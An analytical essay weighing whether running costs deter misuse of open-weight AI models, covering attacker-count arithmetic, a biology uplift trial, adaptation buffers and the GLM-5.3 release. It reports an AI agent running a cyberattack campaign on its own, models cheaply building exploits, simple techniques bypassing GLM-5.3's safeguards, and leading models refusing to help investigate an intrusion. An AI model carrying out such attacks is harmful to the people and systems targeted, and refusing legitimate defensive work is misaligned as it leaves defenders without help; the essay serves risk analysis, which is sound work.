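Suppose that *N* people could obtain the model, that a share *q* of them are willing and skilled enough to use it for some particular harm, and that a share *s* can pay. The expected number of capable actors is

*A* = *N* × *q* × *s*.

If *q*, the share of people who are both willing and skilled, is one in 100 million, a population of a billion would be expected to include ten such people. If only 1 per cent of them can pay, the expected number of capable actors, *A*, is 0.1. If people's circumstances are independent, the chance that at least one capable actor exists is 1 − *e*^(−*A*), or roughly one in ten.

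The table applies this to four prices. All the shares are invented, since nobody knows how much money would-be attackers have.

| Price of a success | Share of the ten who can pay | Expected capable actors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| $10,000 | 10% | 1 | 63% |
| $1,000 | 60% | 6 | 99.8% |
| $50 | 100% | 10 | Over 99.9% |

On these numbers, lowering the cost from $100,000 to $1,000 makes it almost certain that a capable attacker exists, and lowering it further to $50 changes little. A price barrier against a catastrophe therefore has to be very high to offer much protection. AISI's estimate of $46 for a long hacking run with GLM-5.2 is below the bottom row, although a task that rarely succeeds would cost far more per success.

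### Who has the money

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. Someone with years of training in biology or computing probably earns more than average, so the share who can pay may be much higher among skilled people than in the population as a whole. If half of the ten can pay, *A* is 5 instead of 0.1. Poverty may push some people towards crime, which would lower the share, but someone planning a final act of destruction can spend all their savings and borrow money they never expect to repay.

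Groups can pool money. Twenty people with $500 each have $10,000, and only one of them needs to know how to use the model. A rich sympathiser could also cover the whole cost. Governments and large criminal businesses can buy the server.

This also weakens the fourth premise. If well-funded groups caused 90 per cent of the damage from some kind of attack, a price that excluded everyone else would prevent at most 10 per cent of it. Pandemics may be different, because a government has strong reasons not to release a pathogen that would also kill its own citizens. Non-state actors therefore matter more for pandemics, and the price would stop some of them.

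*q* isn't fixed either, because a good model can supply some of the missing skill. The ten people in the example might be the skilled 1 per cent of 1,000 willing people. If a model raised that share to 10 per cent, 100 people would be both willing and skilled, and the expected number of actors would be one even if only 1 per cent of them could pay. The better model would have cancelled most of the protection that the price gave.

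### One success or many

How much a price limits an attacker depends on how many successes the attacker needs. Consider three people with $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000. If a success costs $100, each of them can afford at least one, and together they can afford 1,110. If the cost rises to $5,000, two of them can still afford at least one, but the total they can afford falls by 98 per cent, to 22.

For a harm that takes only one success, such as the release of a pathogen, the main concern is that two people can still act. Ord makes this exception for a few high-value tasks. For mass fraud, the fall from 1,110 people to 22 matters far more.

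| Harm | What the attacker needs from the model | Effect of ten times higher running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Making a pathogen | A few correct answers, followed by laboratory work | Almost none on anyone who can still pay |
| Breaking into one chosen company | One successful attack | Almost none on anyone who can still pay |
| Attacking a widely used program | One working method, which may then serve against many victims | Small once the method exists |
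| Mass fraud | A steady supply of messages and conversations | A tenth as many for the same money |
| Running thousands of agents day and night | Computing for every agent | A tenth as many agents |

Running costs can make a crime committed for money unprofitable for everyone, regardless of their savings. If a scam earns $3 per attempt on average and the tokens cost $5, it loses money for rich and poor fraudsters alike. If the tokens cost 10 cents, even a poor fraudster can start small and reinvest the profits. At present token prices, running costs would protect mainly against scams that earn very little per attempt.

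Hacking belongs partly in both groups. An exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, can cost a lot to develop but little to reuse. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of a person's attention. Anthropic ran the test in isolation, and a browser with both flaws fixed would presumably have resisted the exploit. But if the result is typical, almost anyone could afford to develop such an exploit, and someone who has one can try it on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the fixes.

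### Where computing is not the main obstacle

In biology, an attacker has to do practical work that no amount of inference can replace. The best public evidence on how much a model helps with this work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

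Over eight weeks, the participants worked by themselves in an equipped laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five people without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

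The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The group with models also got further on average in every task that Hong and colleagues divided into steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues devised a statistical analysis that pooled the results of the different tasks. They estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.69 to 2.35. At that rate, the ten people in the earlier example would become about 13, or 24 at the top of the interval.

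Compute costs were trivial in this trial. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost $14 even at $10 per million. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and beginners were unlikely to notice.

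The trial doesn't show that models are harmless in biology. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, with some newer ones added near the end, and later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back. It also didn't test heavy spending, since asking a chatbot 23 questions a day is very different from using 100 million tokens on one problem.

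Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain all of this and join the tasks together. These obstacles would remain even if inference were free, so a fall in its price matters less for this harm than for an attack carried out entirely on computers.

Computing power isn't always the main obstacle in hacking either. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from UT Austin RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas, describes the recovered log of an agent that searched for targets and launched attacks after a single human prompt. When the agent found that one program had only 84 live installations, probably none of them vulnerable, it looked for flaws in more widely used software. According to UT Austin RSOC, ordinary good configuration stopped it. The agent could move on to other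 targets at little cost, but spending more on tokens wouldn't have got it into properly configured systems.

### Which models attackers use

Known attacks give mixed evidence on whether running costs keep criminals away from open-weight models. The man who blew up the Cybertruck in Las Vegas had used ChatGPT, a closed system. In August 2026, CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reported that, according to the Israeli security company Dream, suspected Chinese hackers had used open-source models against Taiwan's government.

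Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* adds that the attack spread to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed this without blaming a particular state. The operator had combined two open-source agent projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, into a system that could pursue up to eight lines of work in parallel. Both are scaffolds, which can often work with either open or closed models, so knowing that the attackers used them is little help in estimating what they paid for inference. If a government was behind the attack, the case is also very weak evidence of what someone with $100 could do.

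Even a long list of attackers who used closed models would be poor evidence that open ones cost too much, because companies that host closed models can see misuse on their own servers and publish reports about it. Suppose 100 attackers use closed models and 100 run open ones privately. If the companies catch 20 of the first group and investigators identify the model in only two cases from the second, closed models will appear ten times as popular even though the groups are the same size.

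If attackers do prefer closed models, it may be because those models are more capable or because attackers already know how to use them. Cost is an unlikely reason to choose a closed model over a hosted open one, because the open models in AISI's tests were cheaper per run. An attacker who pays $85 for a run with Claude Opus when one with GLM-5.2 costs $46 isn't short of money for tokens. A preference for hosted models, open or closed, over models run on private machines would fit the view that entry costs matter, but convenience would explain it equally well.

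If many more attackers started using an open model soon after it became cheaper to run, with no change in its abilities, that would be better evidence that cost had kept them from using it. Seized messages in which criminals complain about GPU prices would also help.

### Why the largest spenders get there first

A high price that eventually falls can still be useful if defenders get an ability before attackers do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why they might. It examines the cost of training models, which also falls quickly. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

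Cheaper training has two effects in this model. More people can afford a given level of performance, which is the access effect. The performance effect is that the same money buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move further ahead. A new dangerous ability should therefore appear first at a company that spends heavily, then at smaller companies, and finally among individuals. By the time individuals have it, the big spender has better AI, which it may be able to use for defence. Falling running costs produce the same order, since rich users can afford a new ability first.

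Pilz and colleagues identify two situations in which this lead is worth less. First, performance may reach a ceiling beyond which a better model is no more useful, so smaller actors catch up. They note that a big spender could still run many more copies of the model, an advantage that comes from inference rather than training. Second, some technologies favour the attacker so strongly that a better model doesn't help the defender enough. In their example, a program that predicts protein shapes might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker program.

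Publishing weights removes much of the delay. In the basic version of their model, people can use only the models they train themselves. Once a company publishes its weights, everyone skips the cost of training on the same day, and only the cost of running the model remains. If *L* is the time between the first closed model with an ability and the first open one, a person with budget *B* has to wait about

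*L* + ln(*C*/*B*) / ln *f*,

where the second term is the delay formula for a price *C* that falls by a factor of *f* each year. It is zero for anyone who can already pay. AISI calls *L* preparation time for defenders. For hacking, its estimate of 4 to 7 months is down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. With *L* at five months and costs falling fivefold a year, someone with $100 would wait 22 months for an attack that costs $1,000. For an exploit that costs $20, almost everyone waits only the five months.

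### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from malicious people through chip controls, technical safeguards and secrecy about weights. She thinks such measures can delay the spread of an ability but can't stop it for good.

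Toner argues that misuse usually depends on a fixed level of ability. She imagines nuclear technology improving until a bomb needs so little uranium that anyone with a large plot of land has enough in the soil. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people, with less and less effect. This is a gradual version of Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, and Toner thinks AI is closer to it than real nuclear weapons are. Export controls can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from putting eight GPUs in a basement.

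Toner would use the buffer to make society harder to harm. For hacking, she suggests helping operators of power grids and similar systems improve their security, building new abilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, and investing in disease monitoring and in vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses. She offers these as illustrations, since she isn't an expert in either field.

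*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected when a given AI capability has spread to a given extent. In terms of the earlier calculation, a cost barrier reduces the number of capable actors, while adaptation reduces the damage each can do. Adaptation also works against rich attackers, whom a cost barrier doesn't affect.

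Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Several threats might arrive at once, or a new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She still supports modest delays, including the usual gap between a closed model and its open equivalent, because they give defenders more time.

### The release of GLM-5.3

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Within five months, Z.AI had published GLM-5.3, an open model that came close to matching it. On ExploitBench's Chrome tasks, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to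 Kumari.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, and they tested both companies' models themselves. They report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, but never got past those of the protected Claude models. They also accept that the open model can help defenders.

Z.AI delayed publishing the weights by two weeks, which added a short buffer. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. Concordia wrote its risk framework with Z.AI, so Wagner isn't a wholly independent observer. Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged it couldn't control what people did with the model after releasing the weights.

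Two weeks is very little time to repair software. Z.AI and security teams in China had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects but had publicly disclosed only 53 by the time of the announcement, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Developers normally repair a flaw before anyone publishes the details, so most of the undisclosed flaws were probably still unrepaired.

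Running costs did little to lengthen this buffer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of Kimi K3's. At 4.25 bits per parameter, the model would take up 170 GB, which fits easily on the $22,299 Mac Studio. Z.AI's licence also lets any company host the model without the separate agreement that Moonshot requires from large hosts.

Waiting for a better model also helped an attacker more than spending extra money on the old one. On ExploitGym, another test of writing exploits, tripling the time budget raised GLM-5.2's score from 29 tasks to 39, while GLM-5.3 completed 105 with the smaller budget. My Big Plunge reports these figures, which are Z.AI's own. Z.AI says it got the improvement by further training GLM-5.2's base model. A well-funded group with suitable training methods might have done something similar with the public weights,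 and Toner worries about sudden gains of this kind.

### Making the delay count

Finding flaws protects nobody until software companies repair them and users install the repairs. Suppose defenders repair and install fixes for half of the remaining flaws every six months. A buffer of four months then leaves 63 per cent of them open, and one of seven months leaves 45 per cent. Extending the buffer by two weeks would close only about 5 per cent of the flaws still open, while extending it by a year would close three quarters. Doubling the speed of repairs would achieve as much as doubling the length of the buffer, and would also help against attackers who can already afford to run the model.

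Defenders also need access to good models during the buffer. The programmer antirez, creator of the database Redis, argues that restricted programmes leave out many volunteers who maintain open-source software, while well-connected attackers find other ways to get strong models. Hugging Face had a similar problem when it investigated an intrusion by OpenAI's models in July 2026. The leading American models refused to help, so it used GLM-5.2, according to Axios. A staged release protects more people if the first stage includes the maintainers of widely used software, whether or not they can pay. Z.AI took a step in this direction by offering to scan open-source projects for flaws.

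Antirez considers leaks more dangerous than releases. A closed model is only a few terabytes of data, and one employee with access could copy it before anyone outside the company knew what it could do. *L* would then be zero, and defenders would have only the delay from running costs.
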